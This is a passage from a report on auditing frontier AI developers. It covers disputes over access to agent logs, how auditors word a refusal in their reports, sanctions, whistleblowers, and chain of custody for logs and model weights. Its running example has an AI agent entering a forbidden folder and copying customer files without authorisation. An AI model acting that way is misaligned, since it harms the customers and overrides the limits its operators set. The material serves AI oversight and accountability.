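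The exception for urgent cases could justify stopping deletion at once, but would rarely justify reading the logs before a hearing.

The European Commission has now issued Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the more detailed rules on model evaluations that Article 92 requires and also covers fines. According to the law firm CMS, the draft gave providers a right to be heard and access to the Commission's file in proceedings that might end in a fine. These rights help a developer contest a penalty, but they may come long after the dispute over access to the model has ended. The draft also let the Commission demand model weights, which could be the developer's most valuable secrets.

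### Hearings after the auditor has read the evidence

Sometimes a developer objects late because it handed over an item by mistake. The FTC's rules for privileged material offer one way to handle this. If a company took reasonable precautions and promptly reports the mistake, FTC staff must return the material, destroy it, or set it aside until a judge can rule. The company has to preserve it in the meantime. An AI auditor who finds a lawyer's email among the logs could similarly stop reading, seal the email and tell the developer.

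In FTC interviews, by contrast, a witness or her lawyer can state an objection for the record, but she still has to answer unless the answer would reveal privileged or similarly protected information. This approach suits complaints that a question is irrelevant or badly worded, because the investigator can disregard the answer later. It would be unfair if the answer revealed a trade secret, because the witness couldn't take it back.

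An audit contract could require a hearing before the auditor reads an item if reading it would cause irreversible harm. An objection that the auditor has misunderstood an entry can wait, and is easier to judge once the auditor has explained how the entry supports a finding.

### Who should decide

The possible deciders differ in speed, expertise, neutrality and power. The speeds here are rough estimates for an AI audit.

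| Decider | Speed | Technical expertise | Neutrality | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Hours | High | Low, because the auditor wants the evidence | Controls only its own report |
| Developer's board committee | Days | Can ask the company's engineers | Low, because it answers to the company | Can order staff to comply, but can't bind the auditor |
| Agreed mediator | Days, if appointed in advance | High, if the parties choose a specialist | High, if both sides choose and pay | None, unless the parties agree |
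| Agreed arbitrator | Days to weeks, if appointed in advance | High, if the parties choose a specialist | High, if both sides choose and pay | Binds the parties; a court may need to enforce the ruling |
| Regulator | Weeks to months | Varies | Lower if the regulator made the request | Depends on the statute |
| Court | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | Usually needs expert help | High | Can order compliance and punish disobedience |

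If the auditor had to read an item to rule on an objection to its disclosure, reading it would cause the harm that the hearing is supposed to prevent. The auditor can still withdraw an unnecessary request or accept a masked copy, which will probably settle many disputes. The developer's board committee is also a useful first step because it can overrule a cautious lawyer and release logs the same day, but its refusal shouldn't be final.

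In *Akzo*, lawyers' associations proposed that a hearing officer or an independent arbitrator should consider privilege claims. The judgment instead followed an earlier ruling that the Commission itself decides whether a company has to produce a document, subject to review by the EU courts. A private auditor and a developer can choose someone else to decide these claims.

The independent mediator whom Brundage and colleagues recommend might suggest a shorter period or a masked sample that neither side had considered. But mediators don't normally impose a solution, so a developer that benefits from delay can refuse to agree. The proposal also leaves it to the contract to specify who appoints the mediator, how many days the process may take, who holds the logs in the meantime and what happens if mediation fails.

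In a contractual audit, an arbitrator seems the best choice to decide any dispute that mediation doesn't settle. The parties should appoint the arbitrator and a substitute before the audit starts, because finding someone acceptable to both sides during a dispute could take weeks. The arbitrator could often rule from a description of the item, as officials do with a privileged letter, and open the sealed copy only if the description wasn't enough.

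The contract should also specify what happens if the arbitrator misses the deadline. The safest default is to preserve the logs and keep them sealed. A developer could still benefit from dragging out the hearing, so the auditor should be free to report on time that the question is unresolved.

If a statute requires the audit, an official or a court should probably make the binding decision on objections, because there are constitutional limits on delegating public power to private parties. An agreed arbitrator could still hear the technical arguments first and recommend an answer.

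None of these decision-makers automatically hears from the people whose information is in the logs. The FTC procedure, for example, lets the recipient of a demand file a petition. A hospital whose patients appear in an AI developer's logs would have to rely on the developer to object, and the developer might drop that objection in exchange for better protection of its own secrets. Notifying thousands of customers could delay the audit for weeks. A practical compromise is to mask the logs first, and notify only the customers whose unmasked data the auditor wants to read.

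### Commenting on the draft report

The developer's last chance to object comes after the auditor has drafted the report. Brundage and colleagues propose a right to correct factual errors, but this right shouldn't give the developer undue influence over the conclusions. Suppose the auditor writes that the agent entered a forbidden folder five times, and the developer produces records showing that two of those entries came from an engineer's test account. The auditor should check the records and change the number to three. If the developer then asks the auditor to call the three entries "unexpected" instead of "unauthorised", it is disputing a judgement. The auditor should consider the developer's reasons but may keep the original word.

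The FTC lets a witness change the transcript of her testimony, even in substance, but the investigator marks each change on the transcript with the witness's reasons for it. If she hasn't signed the transcript within 30 days of getting the chance to read it, the investigator signs it and notes why she didn't. An auditor could similarly record each correction the developer requested, the evidence for it and the auditor's answer. The comment period should end on a fixed date, so that the developer can't delay the report by not responding.

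If a disagreement remains, the contract should require the auditor to include it in the report. The developer could have a page to explain its view in its own words, followed by the auditor's reply. This gives the developer a fair public hearing and makes it easier for the auditor to resist softening a finding to avoid conflict.

The developer shouldn't have the right to approve the text or block publication. The developer should also send redaction requests separately from corrections, with a reason for each. Otherwise it could claim that an accurate but embarrassing sentence is confidential to have it removed. Changes of tone are harder to regulate because an auditor may make them voluntarily, as the Hugging Face investigators did after hearing OpenAI's comments. Publishing a short description of what changed between the draft and the final report would help readers judge how much influence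 the developer had.

Employees should get a chance to comment too. If the report says that the engineer on call ignored an alarm, the auditor should send her that passage directly, because her employer may be content to let her take the blame.

A developer may also respond to the draft with a log that it refused to provide months earlier. If the log is relevant and appears genuine, the auditor must correct any statement it shows to be false, even though it arrived late. But the developer may have picked the one log that helps its case, so the auditor should ask for the surrounding logs, extend the audit if necessary, and state in the report when the developer produced each log.

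## What happens when a developer refuses or obstructs?

A developer may still refuse to hand over the logs after an arbitrator has rejected its objection. An auditor without the power to seize them can then decide only what to write in the report and whether to ask someone else to punish the refusal. Financial auditors have detailed rules for writing such a report. Frontier AI auditors have none, though the Illinois Act's reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" gives them a reason to follow the financial rules.

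### What a financial auditor does

*International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* sets out what an auditor does when managers restrict the audit. The auditor first asks them to lift the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the board, unless all its members are also managers, and looks for other evidence that answers the same question. If the auditor finds enough, the refusal doesn't count as a scope limitation. In the log dispute, the network records of the customer whose files the agent copied might show whether the agent had taken anything from that customer before, but not what agents did to other customers.

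If the gap remains, the auditor has to judge what errors could have gone undetected because of it. A possible error is material if it could affect readers' decisions. It is also pervasive if it isn't confined to particular items, if it could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or if it concerns a disclosure that readers need to understand the accounts. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026) keeps these three tests for pervasiveness.

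If the possible errors are material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which is favourable "except for the possible effects" of the gap. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit or, where withdrawal is impractical or illegal, disclaims an opinion by stating that it doesn't express one.

Suppose a developer withholds logs from an auditor who is checking ten safety commitments. If the logs matter to only one of them, such as a promise to monitor agents for unauthorised access, a qualified opinion would probably be enough. If the developer's incident counts, risk assessments and access controls all depend on the same logs, the auditor should disclaim an opinion. An audit of only the incident the logs cover would almost always end in a disclaimer.

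The American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), is stricter when the client causes the problem. An auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion if the client significantly restricts the audit. There is also a scope limitation when evidence about an uncertain matter is no longer available because of the company's retention policy. By analogy, the developer in the log dispute couldn't avoid a bad report by letting the logs expire.

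Both standards reject the phrase "subject to" as too weak for a qualified opinion. The PCAOB also requires the exception to refer to what might be wrong with the accounts, because readers of an exception for "the limitation on our audit" would learn only that the auditor had difficulties. The auditor has to describe the limitation in its own report rather than leave this to the company's notes, and an AI auditor likewise shouldn't leave it to the developer's system card.

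ISA 705 also stops an auditor from softening a disclaimer. An auditor that disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole can't give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. It must still describe any other problems it found that would have changed its opinion.

Withdrawal suits AI audits less well. If a confidentiality agreement keeps the auditor from explaining why it left, the public learns nothing and the developer can hire someone else. A published disclaimer is usually more useful, so the contract should let the auditor issue one even if the audit ends early.

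### "We could not conclude" and "we presume the worst"

Brundage and colleagues are only partly right that the adverse inferences they recommend would be consistent with ISA 705 and AS 3105. Under ISA 705, an auditor can give an adverse opinion, which says that the accounts are wrong, only after obtaining enough evidence of errors that are both material and pervasive. Missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, however suspicious a refusal to provide it looks.

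A refusal can affect how the auditor assesses fraud risk and whether it is willing to continue the audit. The auditor may therefore search harder for evidence elsewhere, but can't report its suspicion as a finding. The standards support an "adverse inference" in the sense that an unjustified refusal prevents the developer from receiving a clean opinion, but they don't support presuming that the missing logs record earlier thefts.

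Such a presumption can also be poor reasoning. Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the logs show earlier thefts. Developers with such logs would refuse access 90% of the time, and developers with harmless logs would refuse 60% of the time because they have secrets to protect too. After a refusal, the chance of earlier thefts is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%.

Now suppose the auditor offers to read masked logs on the developer's premises, and only 10% of developers with harmless logs would refuse. After a refusal, the chance that the logs contain something harmful rises to 69%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an auditor should offer the least intrusive form of access before treating a refusal as strong evidence.

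American federal courts sometimes presume that lost records were unfavourable to the party that lost them. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies when a party loses electronic records that it should have preserved for a lawsuit, because it didn't take reasonable steps, and the records can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive the other side of the records before presuming that they were unfavourable, telling a jury that it may or must presume this, or deciding the case against the party.

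The committee that drafted the current rule reasoned that records lost through carelessness, even gross carelessness, could have helped either side. If an engineer in the log dispute forgot to switch off deletion, the loss would be weak evidence of what the logs contained. It would be much stronger evidence if a manager read the auditor's request and told her to let the deletion run.

Rule 37(e) covers only lost records. Under another part of Rule 37, a judge can treat disputed facts as proved when a party disobeys an order to produce evidence. In both situations, a judge rules first. An auditor who presumed that missing or withheld evidence was unfavourable to the developer would be deciding its own dispute. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and want a fair process for arbitrating disagreements.

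An audit contract could allow the presumption if the developer defies an arbitrator's ruling, or if the arbitrator finds that the developer destroyed records to keep them from the auditor. The presumption should cover only the question the records would have answered.

### One refusal, three paragraphs

Suppose the developer in the log dispute refuses every form of access, its board supports the refusal, and the auditor gets network records from the one customer. If the logs matter to only one of the developer's commitments, the auditor might write a qualified opinion:

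> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the matter described here, the developer complied with its safety framework in all material respects. The framework commits the developer to detecting and investigating unauthorised access by its agents. We asked for the agent logs from the 90 days before the incident. The developer refused, citing customer data and trade secrets, and declined our offer to read masked logs on its premises. Records from the affected customer show no earlier theft. We could not determine whether agents took files from other customers, or whether the developer would have noticed if they had.

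If the logs support most of what the auditor had to check, the paragraph becomes a disclaimer:

> We do not express an opinion on whether the developer complied with its safety framework. The developer refused to give us the agent logs from the 90 days before the incident. Its incident counts, risk assessment and access controls all depend on those logs, and we found no adequate substitute. We did find that staff had muted an alarm for unauthorised access eleven days before the incident.

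The third version needs a contract that permits the presumption and an arbitrator who has already ruled:

> We conclude that the developer did not meet its commitment to detect and investigate unauthorised access by its agents. We have not seen the agent logs because the developer refused to comply with the arbitrator's order to show them to us. In these circumstances, our contract allows us to presume that the logs would not support the developer's claim. This presumption applies only to that commitment and is not evidence that an earlier theft took place.

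The last sentence is necessary because newspapers might otherwise report that an auditor had discovered more thefts. Even the first two versions need to describe what the auditor could still establish. Gomez and colleagues warn that restricted access can limit assurance to what a policy intends, not whether it works. For example, an auditor who has read only the monitoring policy can confirm that the policy exists, but not that the monitoring works.

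The auditor should show the board the wording of any of these paragraphs before publishing it. Financial auditors do this partly to give the board a chance to supply more information, and a board that reads a draft disclaimer may decide to release the logs.

### Fines and penalties

Few of the available sanctions protect a private AI auditor:

| Rule | Conduct it covers | Maximum sanction | Use in AI audits |
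|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Denying the Commission access to a model, or failing to answer its information requests correctly | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Applies to evaluations by the Commission and its appointed experts |
| Illinois SB 315 | Failing to have the required audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Applies from 2028; may not cover a refusal of access |
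| FRONTIER Act | Breaches of proposed federal duties | $1 million per violation per day | A bill only |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 303 | Improperly influencing an auditor of a listed company's accounts | Civil enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission | An analogy |
| Rule 37(e) | Losing electronic records needed in a lawsuit | Loss of the case | An analogy, unless the dispute leads to a federal lawsuit |

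Only the fines under Article 101 are likely to worry a large developer. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, even if it denied access through negligence.

The largest penalty for a first violation in Illinois is about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate audit to cost. The Attorney General's argument that an audit without access isn't the required audit has some support in the wording. The Illinois General Assembly penalised the failure to have an audit "as required by subsection (d)", and that subsection also gives the auditor a right of access. The developer could reply that an auditor did perform the audit, and that it merely ended in a disclaimer.

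The Attorney General could also argue that a developer that publishes a disclaimer has failed to publish a "compliant document", which is punishable too. The developer must publish the audit report, which must describe whether the developer substantially complied, and a disclaimer doesn't do that. If the auditor withdraws and nobody replaces it, the violation is much clearer because there has been no audit.

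A developer that hides a refusal might also break the ban on materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, though the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. No court has tested these arguments, and it would be simpler for Illinois lawmakers to add refusal of access to the list of violations.

A daily penalty, like the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act, would put more pressure on a developer that hopes to outlast the auditor. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the bill would set penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day and give licensed verifiers access to unredacted material. If the penalty covered refusals of access, a 30-day refusal could cost up to $30 million. The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

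Section 303 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids officers and directors of listed companies, and people acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing a financial auditor in order to make the company's accounts materially misleading. An executive who threatened to replace an accounting firm unless it skipped an important check could break this law. The law wouldn't cover the same threat against a firm checking the company's AI safety commitments.

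The Illinois General Assembly forbade developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's results, but the auditor still has an interest in being hired again.

### Obstruction without a refusal

A developer can agree to every request and still prevent a useful audit, for example by delivering the logs two days before the report is due. The auditor should then postpone the report or qualify the opinion, and record the dates of the request and the delivery. The contract could treat any item that arrives too late for review as withheld for that report. Some delays are innocent, so the developer should have a chance to explain.

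A developer can obstruct an audit by sending too much material as well as too little. If 10,000 agent sessions take 15 minutes each to read, four auditors working 40 hours a week would need almost 16 weeks. Sampling and software can shorten the work if the logs are searchable. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have technical support from the company and robust tools for inspecting logs. The auditor could ask for the same search tools that the developer's investigators use. A developer that gave its staff a searchable database but gave the auditor scanned pages would struggle to show that the difference was accidental.

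Coaching is harder to prove. A witness may reasonably reread her emails before an interview, and two engineers may use the same phrase because it appears in the company handbook. The auditor can ask each witness how she prepared, who else was present and which documents she read, though lawyers' advice may be privileged. If three engineers give the same polished account of an incident, the auditor should ask for details that a script would probably leave out, such as who called whom.

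The developer may also dismiss the auditor. Listed American companies have to announce a change of financial auditor within four business days and disclose recent disagreements. The former auditor then states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account. The Illinois Act has no comparable rule, so a developer could dismiss an auditor that was about to decline to give an opinion, then publish a report by its replacement. The audit contract should let a dismissed auditor brief its successor and publish the date of its dismissal, what work was unfinished and which requests the developer had not met.

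### Staff who speak to auditors

An engineer in Illinois who tells an auditor about missing logs may not be protected from retaliation, even after the state's new Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act bans retaliation against "covered employees", whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act lists the Attorney General, the state's emergency management agency, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, and a covered colleague with authority to investigate as recipients of these reports, but not auditors.

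A covered employee who knows that her employer is hiding logs from an auditor would be safer telling the Attorney General, if she has reasonable cause to believe hiding them violates the Act. She could also use the anonymous internal channel that large developers must provide, and the developer would have to send her monthly updates. The company's officers and directors see these reports every quarter, except for any officer or director she accuses.

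The Act doesn't list retaliation as a punishable violation or give an employee who suffers it a right to sue. She would have to rely on other laws, such as Illinois's older Whistleblower Act, which can also protect employees outside the covered group. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that Illinois took its protections from California's law, in force since January 2026, and that New York's law has no such provisions.

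The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who report through a company's internal channel or to the authorities. An outside party may run the internal channel, and the directive's preamble gives auditors as an example. A developer could therefore appoint its auditor to receive reports, though the auditor would have to keep the whistleblower's identity confidential.

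For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues propose protected whistleblowing channels and bounties for employees who reveal that a company has withheld evidence. A bounty might persuade someone to risk her career, but it could also attract weak accusations, so the auditor would need to corroborate each report before relying on it.

An audit contract gives staff limited protection, because they aren't parties to it and may be unable to enforce it. The developer should therefore promise its staff directly, in writing and before the first interview, that it won't retaliate against anyone who speaks to the auditors in good faith.

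## How is evidence kept intact after it is collected?

Suppose the auditor reads the logs and reports that the agent had entered a forbidden folder five times before the incident. The developer may reply that the auditor's file isn't the one it handed over, or that someone edited the file during the dispute. To answer, the auditor needs a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held the file, when and where they held it, and what they did to it. The AI laws don't explain how to keep one, so auditors have to borrow the method from criminal and legal investigations.

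The main international standard, ISO/IEC 27037 (*Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence*, 2012), names the steps but leaves the choice of tools to the investigator. Guttman, White and Walraven (2022) wrote *Digital Evidence Preservation* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Their guide gives more practical advice, mainly to people who store evidence for the police.

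### Capturing the logs

ISO/IEC calls the first step identification, which means finding, recognising and documenting possible evidence. In the log dispute, the auditor can copy most of the details from the written request and add which system produced the logs. This prevents a later argument about which logs the auditor meant.

The next step is acquisition, which means copying a defined set of data. An engineer can't freeze a log server that customers are using, so she exports every entry between two exact times. The record should include the query she ran, the software version, the number of entries, any error messages and the name of anyone who watched. If someone doubts the export, another engineer can use the record to repeat it.

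She should also compare the server's clock with a reliable one. If the server's clock is three minutes fast, an event logged at 14:04 happened at 14:01, perhaps just before the customer withdrew the agent's permission.

Exporting each customer's sessions as a separate file makes them much easier to delete if, for example, a hospital successfully objects to the auditor keeping its sessions. Guttman and colleagues warn that evidence managers have no tools for removing part of a disk image, a complete copy of a storage device. Managers can only exclude the unwanted part from analysis and leave a note everywhere someone might open the image.

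### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 32-byte fingerprint, usually written as 64 letters and digits, whether the file contains one word or 90 days of logs. Even a small change to the file produces a completely different hash. For example, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If the engineer hashes the export and the auditor gets the same hash months later, the file hasn't changed.

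A hash doesn't show who made the file, when they made it or whether its contents are true. It also can't reveal changes made before it was computed, so Guttman and colleagues recommend hashing as close to collection as possible. Anyone who can edit both the file and the stored hash can change the file and replace the hash with a new one that matches, so the hash has to be kept where people with access to the evidence can't alter it. Emailing the hash to the other side can be enough.

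Researchers can make two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. Guttman and colleagues still accept these older methods where necessary, but an audit contract should exclude them, because a developer that produces its own logs could prepare two versions of a log with the same hash in advance.

A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering, since a failing disk can change a single bit. The auditor should first try a backup copy. Hashes of smaller blocks of the file can also show which part has changed, so the auditor can still use the rest.

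### Signatures and timestamps

The auditor could invent a hash and claim that it came from the developer. A digital signature guards against this. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In the log dispute, the engineer and the auditor should both sign the hash, so that neither can later deny which file they agreed on.

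A digital signature proves only that someone used the private key. A thief or a colleague might have used it, so the record needs separate confirmation of whose key it is and who had access to it. An engineer who signs a log has not necessarily read it or vouched for every entry.

A signature doesn't reliably show when a file was signed, because the signer can set their computer's clock to any date. To get a trusted timestamp, the auditor sends the file's hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. The service never receives the file. The timestamp proves that the hash existed by that time, but not when the file was made. In the log dispute, a timestamp from the day of the export would show that the auditor didn't edit the logs later to fit the draft report.

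### Checking one entry among a million

The auditor needs the whole file to check its hash. That is a problem if the arbitrator has allowed the auditor to read only a few hundred sessions. With a Merkle tree, the auditor can check one entry without seeing the others.

The developer's software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. Suppose there are eight entries and the auditor wants to check entry 3. The developer supplies that entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash for entry 4, and hashes again. The auditor then does the same with the other two hashes and should get the root that both sides signed on the day of the export.

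Each additional hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. For about a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), the proof needs

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

The tree also helps with masking. A masked log has a different hash from the original, so it could look altered. If the tree treats each field of a log entry as a separate item, the developer can replace the contents of a customer's file with their hash, and the auditor can still check the time, tool and permission in the same entry. The software should add a long random number to each item before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could hash every name on a list of likely customers and look for matches.

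However, a Merkle tree can't show that the developer put every entry into it.

A simpler method is a hash chain, in which each record includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an old record changes every later hash. Guttman and colleagues consider hash chains useful but think that a blockchain, a database shared among many computers, has too much overhead for most evidence units. An audit has only a few parties, so the developer, auditor and custodian can each keep a signed copy of the root instead.

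### Storage and access

Guttman and colleagues recommend storing evidence on a system that has no internet connection, gives each user a separate login and records every access. A backup should be kept far enough away to survive a fire at the main site. Before sending a copy to the custodian, the engineer should encrypt it and hash both the readable and the encrypted versions. The custodian can then check the encrypted version regularly without being able to read it.

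The key to an encrypted file needs to be protected as carefully as the file itself. Guttman and colleagues mention systems that split a key so that two parties must cooperate to use it. For a disputed log, the auditor, the developer and the arbitrator could each hold one part of the key, and any two parts would open the log. The auditor couldn't open it alone, and the developer couldn't block access if the arbitrator rejected its objection.

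An ordinary drive locked in a safe for ten years may be unreadable when the auditor needs it. Guttman and colleagues expect an unpowered solid-state drive to hold data for less than one year, a hard disk for less than two years and tape for 20. Someone also has to keep either software that can open the file or a second copy in an open format.

METR limits its own staff's access and automatically monitors for unauthorised access to data. These measures mainly protect secrets. METR's description of them doesn't mention hashes or custody records, which an auditor would need to prove that a transcript was unchanged.

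NIST also publishes a guide to physical evidence, which lists the minimum contents of a custody record: what the item is, who held it, when, where, and why. Here is an invented record for item AUD-017, which consists of 412 files of agent logs from 3 December 2026 to 2 March 2027. The full record would give all 64 characters of each hash.

| Date and time (UTC) | Who | Where | What happened | Why | Hash |
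|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2027, 10:12–10:47 | J. Okafor (developer, no. 4417); M. Lind (auditor, no. 08) watched | Developer's log server 3 | Exported, hashed and encrypted the logs | Request 4: preserve | Readable 9f3a61c2…; encrypted 4be07d15… |
| 5 March, 10:55 | Okafor and Lind | Same | Signed both hashes; obtained timestamp | Fix contents and date | Same |
| 5 March, 15:20 | Okafor to P. Reyes (custodian, no. 112) | Custodian's vault, shelf B4 | Handed over encrypted drive in sealed bag 20518 | Objection undecided | Encrypted matches |
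| 25 March, 09:05 | Reyes to Lind | Reading room at developer's office | Opened bag; used Lind's and the arbitrator's key parts; made working copy | Arbitrator's ruling of 24 March | Both match |
| 25 March, 17:30 | Lind to Reyes | Same | Returned drive and working copy in new bag 20533 | End of session | Both match |

In a NIST survey of evidence handlers, 96% of respondents said their organisation records an item's movements, but only 66% said it records the reasons for them. An audit record should include the reasons too. Lind's permission to preserve the logs on 5 March didn't include permission to read them, and the second-to-last column shows when that changed.

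### Analysis, retention and disposal

The auditor should analyse a working copy and leave the sealed copy untouched. If a program counts five entries into the forbidden folder, the auditor should save the program, its settings and the positions of those entries in the log. The developer's expert can then run the program on an identical copy to check that the finding wasn't produced by the auditor's software.

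NIST recommends a separate custody record for anything a laboratory takes from a larger item, such as a fabric cutting. An auditor can likewise keep a separate record for each spreadsheet, masked log or extract for the report, and note which original it came from.

If no law sets a retention period, Guttman and colleagues advise keeping evidence for a fixed time after the case and any appeals end. For an audit, that time could start once the parties have settled any dispute over the published report.

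At the end of the retention period, someone with authority should approve the disposal, and two people should check that they have the right item. They need to use a proper erasure method, because an ordinary delete command usually removes a file's listing but leaves its contents on the disk. They also need to erase the backups. NIST has released a second revision of its guide to erasing storage media, according to slides from NIST's *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026). The auditor should keep the custody record after the logs are erased, because a customer may ask what happened to its data.

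### Model weights

Model weights may be too large to copy easily and too sensitive to leave the developer's premises, but the developer can hash them where they are stored. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which a machine reading one gigabyte per second could hash in about 33 minutes. The auditor would record the hash for each test and ask for a new one when the developer releases the model, to check whether the weights have changed.

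If the hashes match, the stored weights are the same. But the developer could have loaded different weights during the test, or changed the filters and internal instructions around the model. The auditor should therefore watch the weights being loaded, and hash the filters and instructions too. If the hashes differ, the developer may have saved the same weights in another format, so the contract should specify which format to hash.

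A hash can't recover a model that the developer has deleted or made inaccessible. The Hugging Face investigators would have gained little from a hash of the deactivated research model unless OpenAI had been required to make the model available for testing.

### Recording model tests

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so an auditor who repeats a test may get a different answer. Reusing the same seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, makes the same answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Small rounding differences, such as those that occur when a server handles several requests together, can still change a word.

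ISO/IEC distinguishes repeatability, getting the same result on the same equipment, from reproducibility, getting it on different equipment. For a model test, the realistic goal is often a similar failure rate. Suppose the agent enters a forbidden folder in 12 of 200 runs, and in 9 of 200 when the developer repeats the test. That difference could easily be due to chance. If the developer had got 40, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the auditor would look for a change in the model or the test.

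To make the comparison possible, the auditor should record:

- the exact model version and the hash of its weights
- every prompt, including the developer's internal instructions
- the settings, such as the degree of randomness and the limit on answer length, and the seed
- the tools the agent could use, its permissions and the state of the test network
- which filters were on
- every run, including failed and discarded ones, with the complete output.

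Agent logs may lack some of these details. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026) notes that engineers may log only one request in 100, or record that a service answered but not which model version did. They make these choices months or years before a dispute, usually to save money or to make faults easier to find. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging by AI systems, entered its final ballot on 28 August 2026 and may eventually give auditors something to cite when they ask for better records.

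The auditor should also save whatever the agent received from its tools. If the agent read a web page before copying the files, the page may have changed by the time anyone repeats the test.

### Transcripts and interviews

Reports can quote only a tiny part of a transcript that runs to millions of tokens. For each quotation, the auditor should record its position, the hash of the whole transcript and enough surrounding text to show the context. If an AI model helped search or summarise the transcript, the auditor should also record the model's version, instructions and output. Without that record, nobody could trace an error like those GPT-5.6 Sol made in the Hugging Face investigation.

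The recording of an interview, its transcript, the auditor's notes and the engineer's corrections are separate items, and the auditor should hash each one the same day. If the engineer doesn't want a recording, she and the auditor can sign the notes instead.

The developer shouldn't hold these items, because an engineer may have criticised her manager. AB 1405, according to the text on CalMatters, requires a registered auditor to give the developer the documentation needed to demonstrate the basis of the results. If a finding rests on one engineer's statement, that documentation could identify her. The auditor should therefore try to confirm the statement from records that the developer can see without learning who pointed the auditor to them.

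### When the auditor can't keep a copy

Under the strictest security protocols that Illinois allows, the auditor would have no notes or copy of the file to support the finding about the forbidden folder. Someone else could keep the file instead, and the contract could require them to produce it later. The auditor would keep a signed and timestamped hash of the file.

Suppose that two years after the audit, the developer denies the five entries. Whether the substitute works depends on who kept the file:

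| What has happened | Developer kept the file | Escrow agent kept the file |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edited it | The hash reveals the change, but the original may be gone | The hash reveals the change; a backup may survive |
| The developer deleted its copy | The auditor can prove which hash both sides signed, but not what the file contained | The file survives |
| The developer refuses to produce it | The auditor has to enforce the contract | The agent releases it on the arbitrator's order |
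| Hackers attacked the holder | The risk is mostly one the developer already had | There is a second target, though encryption reduces the damage |
| The holder went out of business | The file may pass to a buyer or disappear | The file is safe if the contract named a successor |

An escrow agent, a neutral custodian who releases material only under agreed conditions, is clearly better for holding logs that could embarrass the developer. Model weights should normally stay with the developer, and the contract can require the developer to keep them for a fixed period and run later tests on them.

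Even with an escrow agent, the developer could show the auditor one file and hash another. To prevent this, the auditor should hash the open file during the reading session, and the agent should hash the file again on delivery. A neutral specialist could supply the computer.

An auditor who writes down a log's 64-character hash is taking notes, and carrying the hash out of the building might count as removing material. The contract should expressly allow both. The developer has little reason to object, since nobody can reconstruct a log from its hash.

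The auditor still needs to explain what the five entries mean. If the developer won't let notes leave the premises, the auditor can write them on site, encrypt them with a key the developer doesn't have, and send them to the escrow agent with the logs. If the developer bans notes entirely, this won't work, and the auditor should list the affected findings in the report and say that no written working record supports them.

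A hash alone probably wouldn't satisfy California's ten-year retention rule for registered auditors, because it doesn't show what any result was based on. Having an escrow agent hold the logs and notes for the auditor for ten years would come much closer to satisfying the rule. It isn't settled whether California would count this as the auditor retaining them, so the auditor should ask the state's Government Operations Agency before agreeing to the Illinois restrictions.

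### What courts and regulators require

Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that uses an item in court to offer enough evidence for a reasonable finding that the item is what the party claims. For the output of a computer system, such as a log, the party can describe how the system works and show that it produces accurate results. The rule sets a fairly low threshold, and the other side can still argue that the log is wrong.

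Rule 902 lets a written certificate replace a witness in showing that evidence is authentic. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic system generates, so the engineer who runs the log storage could certify how it works. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a copy is genuine, typically by comparing hashes. The other side must get advance notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate. Neither certificate proves that the agent's log describes events correctly.

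At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery had not yet seen a court order that directly tested the authentication of an agent log. A proposed Rule 707, which would set reliability requirements for some machine-generated evidence, also remained unsettled.

Under AS 1215, the PCAOB's standard on audit documentation, financial auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days of releasing their report. The limit used to be 45 days (Federal Register, 2024). Bramwell, in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, reports that the shorter limit leaves less opportunity to alter documents improperly. The file must identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when. After the deadline, auditors may add material if they record a date, a name and a reason, but they may not delete anything. They must keep the file for seven years.

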